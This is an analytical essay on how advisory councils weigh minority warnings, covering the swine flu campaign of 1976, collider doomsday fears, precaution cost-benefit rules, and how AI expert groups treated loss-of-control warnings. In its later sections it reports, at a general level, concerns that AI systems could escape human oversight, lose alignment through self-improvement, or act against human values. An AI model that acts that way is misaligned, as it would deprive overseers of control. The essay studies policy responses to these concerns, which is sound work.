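Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. They found 88 alleged cases, most of them in a few works critical of health scares and over-regulation. In a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner explain how they judged each case.

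Only four cases met both conditions for a genuine false alarm. First, regulators had suspected a risk and acted against it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
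| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of four apparent false alarms concerned saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The other three involved the swine flu campaign of 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

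Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study was too quick to call a risk real, for example when a company had contaminated its own product, when nobody had found a safe level of exposure, or when regulators had deliberately assumed the worst. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by those standards, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

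The result also depends on how the 32 unresolved cases turn out. Of the other 32 cases, which the study classed as either real or false, one in eight was a false alarm. If every unresolved danger proved imaginary, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36 of the 88 cases, or 41%. That may never be established, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

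The 11 alarms that led to no regulation also matter to a council. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original study's authors later withdrew their support. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case doesn't count as a regulatory false alarm, but the false warning still frightened some British parents into refusing vaccination. The review is good evidence that critics of regulation have exaggerated their list of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often people who raise an alarm are wrong.

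### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In the swine flu case, the majority raised the alarm and a minority warned against the remedy. Early in 1976, a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), presented the evidence to its vaccine advisers on 10 March.

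Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote a history of the affair for the government in 1978, describe the meeting in their chapter *Sencer Decides*. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures because they regarded them as personal judgements, not science. They agreed that new flu strains had always led to pandemics before, and that there was now time to make a vaccine. One member, Reuel Stallones, concluded that "if we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice".

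Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's public health school, wanted to make the vaccine and then wait. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked how the disease and the preparations would have to progress for the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. Alexander spoke so mildly that other members barely remembered the point, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, didn't encourage him to continue. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and flu could cross a city in that time.

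Accounts differ on what the committee agreed. According to the minutes, members wanted the government to produce the vaccine and develop a plan for giving it. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) write that the committee recommended an immunisation programme. In his memorandum to the health secretary, Sencer combined manufacture and immunisation into a single "go or no go" decision, to be made within about two weeks. Only manufacture was that urgent, because drug companies grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and if farmers slaughtered their roosters as usual at the end of the season, production could not restart for months.

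President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, after a meeting of leading scientists unanimously supported it. Many of them felt that he had already decided, according to Hansen and Tickner. Alexander then wrote to Sencer, urging him not to start vaccinating unless there was another outbreak. His letter appears in *Field Trials*, another chapter of the history. Goldfield, a New Jersey health official, shared this view but said on television that about 15% of the population would suffer a disabling reaction. Specialists dismissed his specific fear, about side effects in pregnancy, and so paid less attention to Alexander's general point.

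By June the virus had not appeared anywhere else. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. Albert Sabin, a developer of the polio vaccine who had backed the programme in March, now wanted to stockpile the flu vaccine and train local volunteers who could immunise a whole area within a day or two. CDC officials replied that most immunisation programmes would take two to three months, while a pandemic could spread widely in less than two. They relied on a staff study that assumed emergency clinics would close one day a week. State officials added that their plans had gone too far to change, and a clear majority of the advisers voted to continue.

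The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after ten weeks of vaccination and no sign of a pandemic. According to the CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That implies at least 400 cases among the 40 million people who received it. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

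Alexander's advice would have avoided most of this harm, but he hadn't predicted the syndrome, and waiting had its own dangers. In the 1957 pandemic, flu arrived earlier than expected and doctors gave only about half of the available vaccine. The World Health Organization recommended waiting in 1976. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) argues that this policy relied on patchy surveillance and would have repeated the experience of 1957 and 1968. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar, who had both helped run the programme, still thought it was better to overreact than underreact when lives were at stake.

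A fairer criticism is that Sencer combined the decision to order the vaccine with the decision to use it. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that he could have ordered it at once and used it only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also recommend asking Alexander's question before any such programme begins. Because officials had not agreed on an answer, three months without new cases gave them no definite reason to stop.

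### Colliders and the end of the Earth

The vaccine advisers could at least argue from three earlier pandemics. Physicists had no such record in 1999, when people began to ask whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at the US Energy Department's Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang.

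Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, recounts how the fear spread. After readers of Scientific American asked about black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the collider could not make any, but that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that could in theory convert everything they touched into more of themselves. He added that a catastrophe was not plausible. It would require strange matter to be stable, strangelets to carry a negative charge, the collider to be able to make them, and the resulting strangelets to survive and start absorbing ordinary nuclei. Most physicists thought the early steps in this chain were very unlikely.

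The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner later pointed out that each of them either planned to take part in the collider's research or wanted its results for his own work. One of the four, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the director had to take even an "absurd" safety question seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation.

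The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe. It also noted that fast-moving nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and that the Moon would probably no longer exist if such collisions made dangerous strangelets. The comparison isn't exact, because the argument relied on iron nuclei, and the gold nuclei used at RHIC are more than three times as heavy.

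Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined what these arguments could prove. On cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk over the collider's ten years of planned operation was below about 1 in 10,000. In the first version of their review, the four physicists called a limit of this size "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and refined the limit to 1 in 100,000. With six billion people alive, even that limit allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths.

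A second group of physicists, from the European laboratory CERN, calculated that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million a year and announced that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. This was a mistake, since a yearly risk at that limit would add up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also by Kent, points out that flaws in the limits do not affect the theoretical case for safety. The fear was therefore very probably unfounded, but the critics were right that the review contained serious errors. A council that dismisses a dissent because the conclusion is wrong may miss a correct objection in it.

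*Probing the Improbable* (2008) uses colliders to illustrate a problem with any estimate of a tiny risk. The argument behind the estimate may be flawed, and the chance of a flaw can be much larger than the estimated risk. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

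Johnson reports that before the plutonium-powered Cassini spacecraft flew past the Earth in 1999, NASA estimated the chance of a software error sending it off course at three in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but a few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

Brookhaven's parent department decided for itself whether the collider was safe enough. No other agency regulated the experiment, and American courts rarely review such decisions. By contrast, regulators often act against private companies over a one in a million chance of a single death. Johnson wants judges to hear challenges to experiments like this. Kent proposes that governments agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone designs the experiment, and that they involve experts who have no stake in it. Such experts may know less about the physics,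 but any statistician could have caught the error about 500 million years.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government can't wait until it knows whether a warning is true. Weighing a precaution's cost C against the chance p of a loss L is simple if the precaution is certain to work. If it removes only a share r of the risk, it is worth taking when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (r × L).

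If the precaution costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a $1,000 billion loss, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the initial chance of that loss is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%.

If a precaution costs $2 billion and would prevent a $500 billion disaster, the government breaks even when the warning has a 1 in 250 chance of being right. Over 250 such warnings, it would spend $500 billion on precautions and save $500 billion on average, even though 249 of the warnings would typically concern disasters that were never going to happen. Dissenters can therefore be worth listening to even if they are wrong nearly every time.

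A single member's estimate can raise the average to the 0.4% threshold. If the majority puts the risk at 0.1% and the member puts it at 5%, an arithmetic mean like the one in the ten-expert example reaches 0.4% when the member's weight is just over 6%.

The vaccine advisers in 1976 kept their estimates of the chance of an epidemic to themselves. If they had compared them using this rule, they might have found that they disagreed about the programme itself. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if the government did nothing. The programme's budget was $137 million. If vaccination prevented half the loss, the programme was worth the money when the chance of an epidemic was above about 4.6%. The advisers' private estimates ranged from 2% to 20%, with some below that threshold and others above it.

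The share of the loss that vaccination would prevent, r, was also uncertain. In an analysis published on 30 September, six months after Ford's announcement, Schoenbaum and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic and found that vaccinating adults aged 25 and over was justified if more than 59% of them accepted. Only about a fifth of Americans were eventually vaccinated. If the vaccine had prevented only a fifth of the loss, the threshold probability would have been about 11%.

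The simple rule leaves out the harm that a precaution can do. In the 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites from cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. Officials should add the expected harm from any new danger to C, or look for a third option. The American officials required less nitrite and an added ingredient that blocks the carcinogens, and nitrite residues eventually fell to about a fifth of their previous level.

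Irreversible harm is harder to account for. Under the rule, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone counts the same as 60,000 certain deaths, although humanity could recover from those deaths but not from extinction. Some precautions are also irreversible. A government that stockpiles a vaccine can still decide not to use it, but it can't undo an injection. Because the rule compares acting now with never acting, it undervalues cheap steps that keep both choices open.

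It also covers only one warning at a time. If 200 warnings each just passed the threshold in the example, acting on all of them would cost $400 billion. The warnings that reach a council are also likely to overstate the risk. If 1,000 experts each make an honest but imprecise estimate of the same small risk, the few who speak up will mostly be those whose estimates were too high. A council that takes rare disasters seriously therefore needs a way to decide which warnings deserve more of its time.

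### Testing a dissent

A council can begin by asking how the disaster would happen. The strangelet theory described a chain of steps, and physicists could argue about each one. Michelson explained how a gauge would mislead the operators. A member who says only that a technology is too new to trust may be right, but hasn't given colleagues a specific mechanism to examine.

The mechanism should also predict something that people can check before the disaster. If strangelets were dangerous, they should have destroyed the Moon. If internal radiation were as harmful as two CERRIE members believed, it should have caused many more childhood leukaemias. Goldfield's 15% would have shown up quickly in field trials with thousands of volunteers. But this test is biased against warnings about rare events. In a trial of 5,000 people, a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 has about a 5% chance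 of appearing even once. The forecast for the Japan Trench gave a 20% chance over 30 years, which nobody could have checked in time to protect Fukushima.

Sometimes a cheap experiment can settle the question, and a council should normally ask for it before recommending a $2 billion precaution. It should also ask what the result could prove. The British flu experiment suggested that the virus was mild, but six volunteers are too few to rule out a dangerous one. If a virus makes 2% of people seriously ill, there is an 89% chance that none of six volunteers will become seriously ill.

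The dissenter's expertise matters most when others can't check the argument themselves. The dissenter should be an expert in the disputed step, which may not be the report's main subject. For example, the physicists who reviewed the collider knew a great deal about nuclei but made elementary mistakes about risk.

Members should ask about interests on both sides, since a dissenter may have a book to sell or a rival project to promote. Hansen and Tickner cite evidence that some companies recruited reputable scientists in advance to deny or cast doubt on any hazard linked to their products. An interest is a reason to trust someone's judgement less, but it doesn't affect a calculation that anyone can repeat.

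A warning that fails several of these tests could still be true. The tests are better for deciding how much further work a warning deserves than for deciding whether to publish it. The council should also apply them to the majority's assurances, since a claim that something is safe needs a mechanism and evidence too.

### Can dissent harm inquiry?

In a 2015 article about climate scepticism, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that certain kinds of dissent do more harm than good. Scientists who face constant attacks may spend their time answering bad objections, avoid certain topics or soften their conclusions. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent from a scientific claim harms inquiry when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers from the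 costs of a false alarm at the public's expense, and the risks of a false alarm and of a missed danger fall largely on different people.

These conditions mainly describe dissent that plays down a danger, as the Energy Department's climate group did. A minority warning usually asks producers to accept a cost to protect the public, so it would not meet the third condition even if it were careless and wrong. The MMR scare did damage without fitting the definition. A council therefore couldn't use the four conditions to screen out false alarms.

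In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject the search for conditions that identify bad dissent. Scientists often disagree about which standards apply and whether someone has broken them, so a rule against bad dissent would also exclude good dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think attempts to silence or discredit dissenters can discourage useful criticism and make scientists look dogmatic. In their view, bad dissent is harmful largely because people distrust scientists and because politicians argue about the science when they really disagree about values, and it would be better to address those problems directly.

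Biddle and Leuschner are right that answering objections takes time, but a council can limit the time spent by replying once in print, without suppressing the dissent. In 1976 health officials treated public disagreement as disloyalty. A senior epidemiologist agreed with much of what Goldfield said, but told him that the decision had been made and it was time to "close ranks".

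## How two AI advisory groups handled warnings about loss of control

No field trial could settle the question of loss of control, because the AI systems that might cause it did not exist when councils first discussed them. Councils also had no evidence like the Moon's long survival to reason from. A European Union expert group considered such a warning in 2019, and an American committee that advised the President considered one in 2023. Both mentioned the danger in print but recommended little action. The European debate is easier to explain because several participants have described it.

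### The European draft

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and chose 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Their first job was to write voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI. Their mandate also included advising on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities", which it listed first, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021).

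The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) included a list of "critical concerns". Four were already familiar: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pose as humans, government scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. Section 5.5 covered possible longer-term concerns. Members wrote that all existing AI worked only in particular domains and needed engineers to specify its goals. They could imagine future developments that seemed very unlikely but might do very great harm, and gave three examples: conscious AI, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI usually means a system that could handle any intellectual task a human can.

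A footnote described the danger of self-improvement. An AGI might build a more powerful successor, which might then build another. Even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that later versions kept them. A very capable later system might therefore "lose alignment with human values" and no longer share people's goals.

The warning described a specific mechanism that members could examine step by step, but the draft contained no estimate of how likely any step was and no evidence that anyone could build such a system. Members themselves called the long-term concerns "by their very nature speculative". They asked only that people keep these possibilities in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them, and that research on self-improving AI follow safety conditions. They did not propose banning or delaying that research.

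Members wrote above section 5.5 that it had been "highly controversial" and that they had not agreed on how concerning the examples were. They asked the public for help. Readers of the draft could therefore see the warning, the reasoning behind it and the group's disagreement, but not how many members were on each side.

### From a section to a footnote

Public comments didn't settle the argument, because the more than 500 people and organisations who responded disagreed about AGI in much the same way as the members did. This account comes from *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission.

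The group released its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It kept a short paragraph in the main text recommending regular assessments of long-term concerns, but moved the examples to a footnote. There it acknowledged that some people counted AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among these concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". It removed the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its original values, so readers could no longer see why some experts were worried.

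Smuha's account helps to explain this wording. She writes that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines, and that no other point caused as much discussion. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether AGI was such a risk. The final text puts the agreed point in the paragraph and the disputed one in the footnote.

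The words "some" and "many others" suggest that those who took AGI seriously were a minority, but nobody published a count. The group's rules called for consensus and allowed a vote only if members couldn't reach it. Any member could write a dissenting opinion instead of signing. All 52 signed, and the first page of the guidelines states that not every member agreed with every statement.

A consensus rule makes it hard to keep a controversial passage in a report, especially in such a large group. Suppose each member independently has a 3% chance of being willing to block the report over a passage. The chance that at least one member would do so is about 31% in a council of 12 and about 79% in a group of 52. Members who want the passage can also threaten to block the report, but a chair looking for a compromise will often find it easier to shorten a disputed paragraph than to win over its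 opponents.

### Who opposed the warning

The best-known criticism of the guidelines came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. He had two complaints, which people often treat as one. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with him and other members, describes both.

One complaint was about "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons research and the scoring of citizens. Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

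His other complaint was that the group had gutted the section on long-term risks, which he had helped to write. He conceded that its scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. According to Klöver and Fanta, two members from outside industry, the AI ethics specialist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in.

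The article quotes neither of them and gives no reasons for the threats, so its account is one-sided. Floridi's reasons may have been similar to the views in his 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, where he argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that fear of them distracted people from the real problems of digital technology. Someone who believes this could reasonably refuse to put his name to a section on self-improving AGI, just as members of the CERRIE radiation committee refused to help publish claims they thought were false. Dignum's reasons may have been similar or quite different.

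Smuha writes that on the most controversial questions, including AGI, members often did not divide according to the groups they came from. This supports the broader point that the dispute was not simply between companies and everyone else. As the Commission's coordinator, she had an interest in defending the process. But Klöver and Fanta, who were highly critical of it, also name ethicists as the opponents of the long-term section, which makes both accounts more credible.

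### Explaining the European outcome

Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry members, exactly half the group, with 23 from companies and three from lobby associations. They count only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the lobby group Digitaleurope as the most active, and said Bonefeld-Dahl had got the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

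This makes membership a good explanation for the loss of the red lines, which could have cost companies money, but a weaker one for the footnote. The long-term section would have cost a company that sold facial recognition or credit scoring nothing, and two determined ethicists could have held up a consensus without industry's help.

The weakness of the evidence is a better explanation. In early 2019 nobody had built anything close to AGI, and members were writing practical advice for developers. A bank that uses software to assess loans can check it for bias, but it can't do anything about self-improving superintelligence. This is a good reason to leave the subject out of a guide for banks, but a less convincing one for removing a request for research. In an invented example, a €10 million research programme that cut the risk of a €10 trillion disaster by one hundredth would be worth its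 cost if the risk were above 1 in 10,000. Metzinger's "very unlikely" could easily mean a higher probability than that.

The mandate expressly included long-term challenges, so it doesn't explain the outcome. However, the Commission had asked for two reports, and the second, on policy and investment, was for governments and EU institutions. A warning that only governments could act on would have fit more naturally there.

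There is little sign of pressure from officials. Commission staff helped prepare the guidelines, but no published account describes an official asking members to cut the section. The Commission did influence the result indirectly by setting a nine-month deadline, which members criticised. They met in person nine times and were still arguing at the end of the last meeting, when a footnote was probably the only compromise they had time to write.

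The warning therefore shrank mainly because the experts disagreed about it and had to produce a text they could all sign. The ministry did not silence anyone. The people who reportedly threatened to leave got most of what they wanted, and those who wanted the longer section signed without it, although Metzinger and his allies could have refused and written a dissent.

Metzinger criticised the guidelines in a newspaper. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of his article, in which he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who was not a member of the group, wrote on his blog that he and Metzinger had drafted some text towards the end but failed to get it into the guidelines. He shared Metzinger's view that the guidelines had lost their substance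 on long-term risks.

Metzinger's praise for the rest of the document suggests that he signed because a formal dissent might have weakened guidelines he thought were better than anything in China or the United States. But a dissent would also have explained to readers how a self-improving system might escape its designers' intentions. Readers learned from the newspaper article that something was missing, but the article didn't include that explanation.

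### The American committee

The claim that all AI worked only in particular domains soon became outdated. By October 2023, the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) was describing AI tools, such as the language models behind chatbots, that people could use "in a vast array of contexts". Its members had much more reason than the Europeans to take general-purpose AI seriously.

The NAIAC was a standing council that Congress required by law. It first met in May 2022 and advised the President and the White House office for AI. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), an archived government page, lists 25 people serving in October 2023. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and another ran a software trade association. The rest came mostly from universities and non-profit groups.

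The law also gave the committee an unusually direct reason to discuss loss of control, because its mandate included the state of AI science and progress towards AGI. Thomas Larsen, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, urged it to do so in *NAIAC Public Comment* (Larsen, 2023), which he sent on 18 October, the day before a public meeting. He wrote about how soon AI might develop extremely dangerous capabilities, why they could threaten national and global security, and what the government should do about it. His warning came from outside the committee, which had no obligation to answer it.

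### Two papers in one month

The committee published two papers on the subject that October. The longer one, NAIAC's *Findings* (2023), resulted from a public hearing that its working group on the future of AI organised on 3 August. It covers dangers from job losses to bioweapons, and mentions loss of control in several places. Members wrote that AI systems might devise ways around the protocols people use to oversee them. They noted a concern that advanced systems could act unpredictably and in ways their developers did not fully understand. They also listed a superintelligent AI that acts against human values as a possible long-term risk.

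The paper's list of remedies was bolder than anything in the European draft. It included licences for some AI systems, "kill switches" for AI that goes rogue, and classified research on how to respond if people accidentally lose control of an AI in a way that threatens national security. But the committee presented these as experts' suggestions and did not recommend them itself.

Members also recorded that experts disagreed about the types of risk, their timing, their likelihood and whether any threatened human existence. The members did not name the experts on either side, count them or give their arguments. A president reading the paper could not have told what share of the witnesses expected a catastrophe.

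The evidence in the paper was also weak. To support the claim that AI might find ways around its safeguards, members cited a newspaper article about researchers who had defeated the safety controls of chatbots, which is evidence about misuse. For the fear that AI could act unpredictably, they cited a web page of AI statistics from *Forbes Advisor*. They cited Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who had warned about loss of control, but only on research and international cooperation, so the committee mentioned the warning without setting out the strongest case for it.

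The other October paper, NAIAC's *Statement* (2023) on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival), was two sentences long. Members wrote that arguments about this risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out discussion of how AI could benefit society.

Both sentences are reasonable, and neither denies that AI could destroy humanity. Someone who put the chance of that at 10% could agree with them, and so could someone who put it at zero. But the sentences only warn against paying too much attention to existential risk. Members did not add the equally reasonable point that existing harms and economic opportunities should not distract from a danger to everyone's survival, so the statement reads as advice to worry about something else.

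### Looking for dissent

Neither paper includes a vote count or a dissent. Minutes might show how members reached their wording, but they are hard to get. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which provided the committee's staff, lists the committee's papers in its official archive, *NAIAC* (2025), but readers must request minutes or agendas by e-mail. According to NIST's official notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), the meeting on 19 October was open to the public and was held to report working groups' findings and identify recommendations. The public could watch the debate there, but not anything members had settled beforehand.

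Members who disagreed with their colleagues could publish their own views. The committee's first annual report had a section for individual members, and Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reprints a joint contribution to it. In October 2023, four members published their own paper, *Proposal*, which argued for managing AI risks in a way that puts people's rights first (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). They included a disclaimer that the paper did not represent the full committee. The committee issued a formal recommendation with almost the same title that month.

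So a small group of members could publish a paper under their own names, and the committee could take up the same cause. NIST's list contains no similar paper about loss of control. Perhaps no member was worried enough to write one, or those who were worried thought the *Findings* covered it well enough or preferred to speak through their own organisations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the working group on the future of AI, but that doesn't show what he argued for there or what he thought of the two-sentence statement.

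### The 2024 safety recommendations

Seven months later the committee returned to the subject more formally. Six members drafted NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety after two expert panels spoke to the committee on 5 March. A quorum of the committee approved the paper, which does not give the vote count.

The committee wrote that the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI was "for now, largely speculative". It attributed this judgement to two of the 15 experts it thanked, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. It defined alignment as making sure that a system's outputs match its designers' intent, and noted that alignment was difficult to measure, though researchers had studied it extensively.

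A speculative risk is not necessarily a small one, just as the C grade for the Japan Trench forecast did not mean a low probability. The committee did not confuse the two. It concluded that the government should fund more research, and that the new US AI Safety Institute should study both immediate and long-term risks, and both simple automated systems and advanced models. Its main worry was that the institute might focus on one kind of danger and neglect the others.

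| Paper | Status | Treatment of loss of control | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Findings*, October 2023 | Information only | Listed in several forms, with experts' ideas for remedies | Experts differ, with no names or numbers |
| Existential risk statement, October 2023 | Information only | Existential risk should not distract from existing risks or benefits | None |
| AI safety paper, May 2024 | Formal advice | No description, but a call to study long-term risks | A note on the debate about weapons risks |

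The warning became vaguer as it moved into a paper with more authority. In 2023 members described AI that escapes human oversight, but only in a document that NIST lists as "non-decisional", meaning it was not a recommendation. The 2024 paper was formal advice, but it said only that long-term risks deserved study and did not explain how people might lose control of an AI system or what the institute should look for.

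The choice of witnesses may have contributed to this. The 15 experts included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, but not Bengio or Russell. A member arguing that the danger was more than speculative would have had to do so without them. This doesn't prove that the committee chose a sceptical panel, since other witnesses may have shared some of their concerns. The paper also cites a long overview of catastrophic AI risks.

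### Explaining the American outcome

The explanation is less certain here than in the European case because no member has published a comparable account of the drafting. The evidence had improved since 2019 but was still open to dispute, and the committee heard from respected scientists who doubted it, so its call for research was sensible.

The broad mandate may have drawn members away from the subject, since they also had to advise on jobs, education, civil rights, competition and police use of AI. NIST lists 19 formal reports, and none has existential risk, loss of control or AGI in its title. That looks like a choice of priorities, because the law mentioned AGI by name.

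Industry held 13 of the 25 seats, including the trade association's, which was about the same share as in Europe, but that share is a poor guide to what members thought about existential risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many critics of that emphasis worked on discrimination, surveillance or labour rights, and they feared that talk of extinction would let companies avoid rules on existing harms. Both a company that wanted no rules and a civil rights group that wanted strict ones could have welcomed the two-sentence statement.

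Pressure from the White House is the least likely explanation. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The administration was taking catastrophic misuse more seriously at the time, so it had no obvious reason to want its advisers to play it down. The following month the committee declared in NAIAC's *Statement* (2023) that it "strongly supports" the order. The committee may well have been ratifying a decision the president had already made, but the policy it endorsed treated advanced AI as dangerous, so its support does not suggest that officials had wanted a reassuring statement in October.

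Most plausibly, members disagreed about priorities as well as probabilities. They wrote a long paper that included everyone's concerns and a short one that nobody had strong grounds to reject. If a minority wanted more, the committee's public papers do not show it.

### Britain and France

Marc Warner, a member of Britain's AI Council who ran the AI company Faculty, gave a much stronger warning, but he did it in an interview. The council's independent experts advised the government on AI from 2019, mainly on research, skills, data and public trust. Warner told the BBC in June 2023 that governments might eventually have to ban sufficiently powerful AGI. He objected that nobody could give a good scientific reason why a system as clever as people, or cleverer, should be safe. He thought governments could regulate AI built for a particular task much as they do other technology.

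Warner had a commercial interest in AI, but a ban on AGI was not an obvious way to advance that interest. It is unclear from the interview whether he had first tried to persuade the council, or how many of his colleagues agreed with him. The interview is therefore evidence that a member could speak out, but not that the council had rejected his warning. The mandate may matter more here than in the other cases, because a council that spends its time on skills and data would not normally discuss a ban.

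Five months later, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that problems in controlling advanced AI could create serious risks. Warner deserves little of the credit, because many better-known scientists had issued similar warnings that spring. But the government took up the subject without waiting for a formal opinion from its council.

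Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up France's AI commission in September 2023 to help make France a leader in AI. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In its only report, published in March 2024, the commission recommended public and private investment of about €5 billion a year for five years and warned against excessive pessimism and optimism.

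Both the mandate and the membership of this commission made a strong warning unlikely. The French government had asked for advice on growth, not for a debate about whether AI might escape human control, and governments that want to compete in a technology usually appoint people who share that aim. It was legitimate to include LeCun, who was one of the world's leading AI researchers and whose doubts about the risk were shared by many of his colleagues. But a commission with such a forceful sceptic needs an equally confident member who disagrees with him to test his view.

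## What a minority can do on today's AI councils

On the European Union's newest AI council, members who doubt that humans could lose control of AI may be in the minority. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel that helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied risks to humanity's survival. We can't tell from the membership list how the panel would vote on a particular danger, but its rules specify how many members must agree before it can act.

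### The EU panel's rules

The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Its strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and ask for changes.

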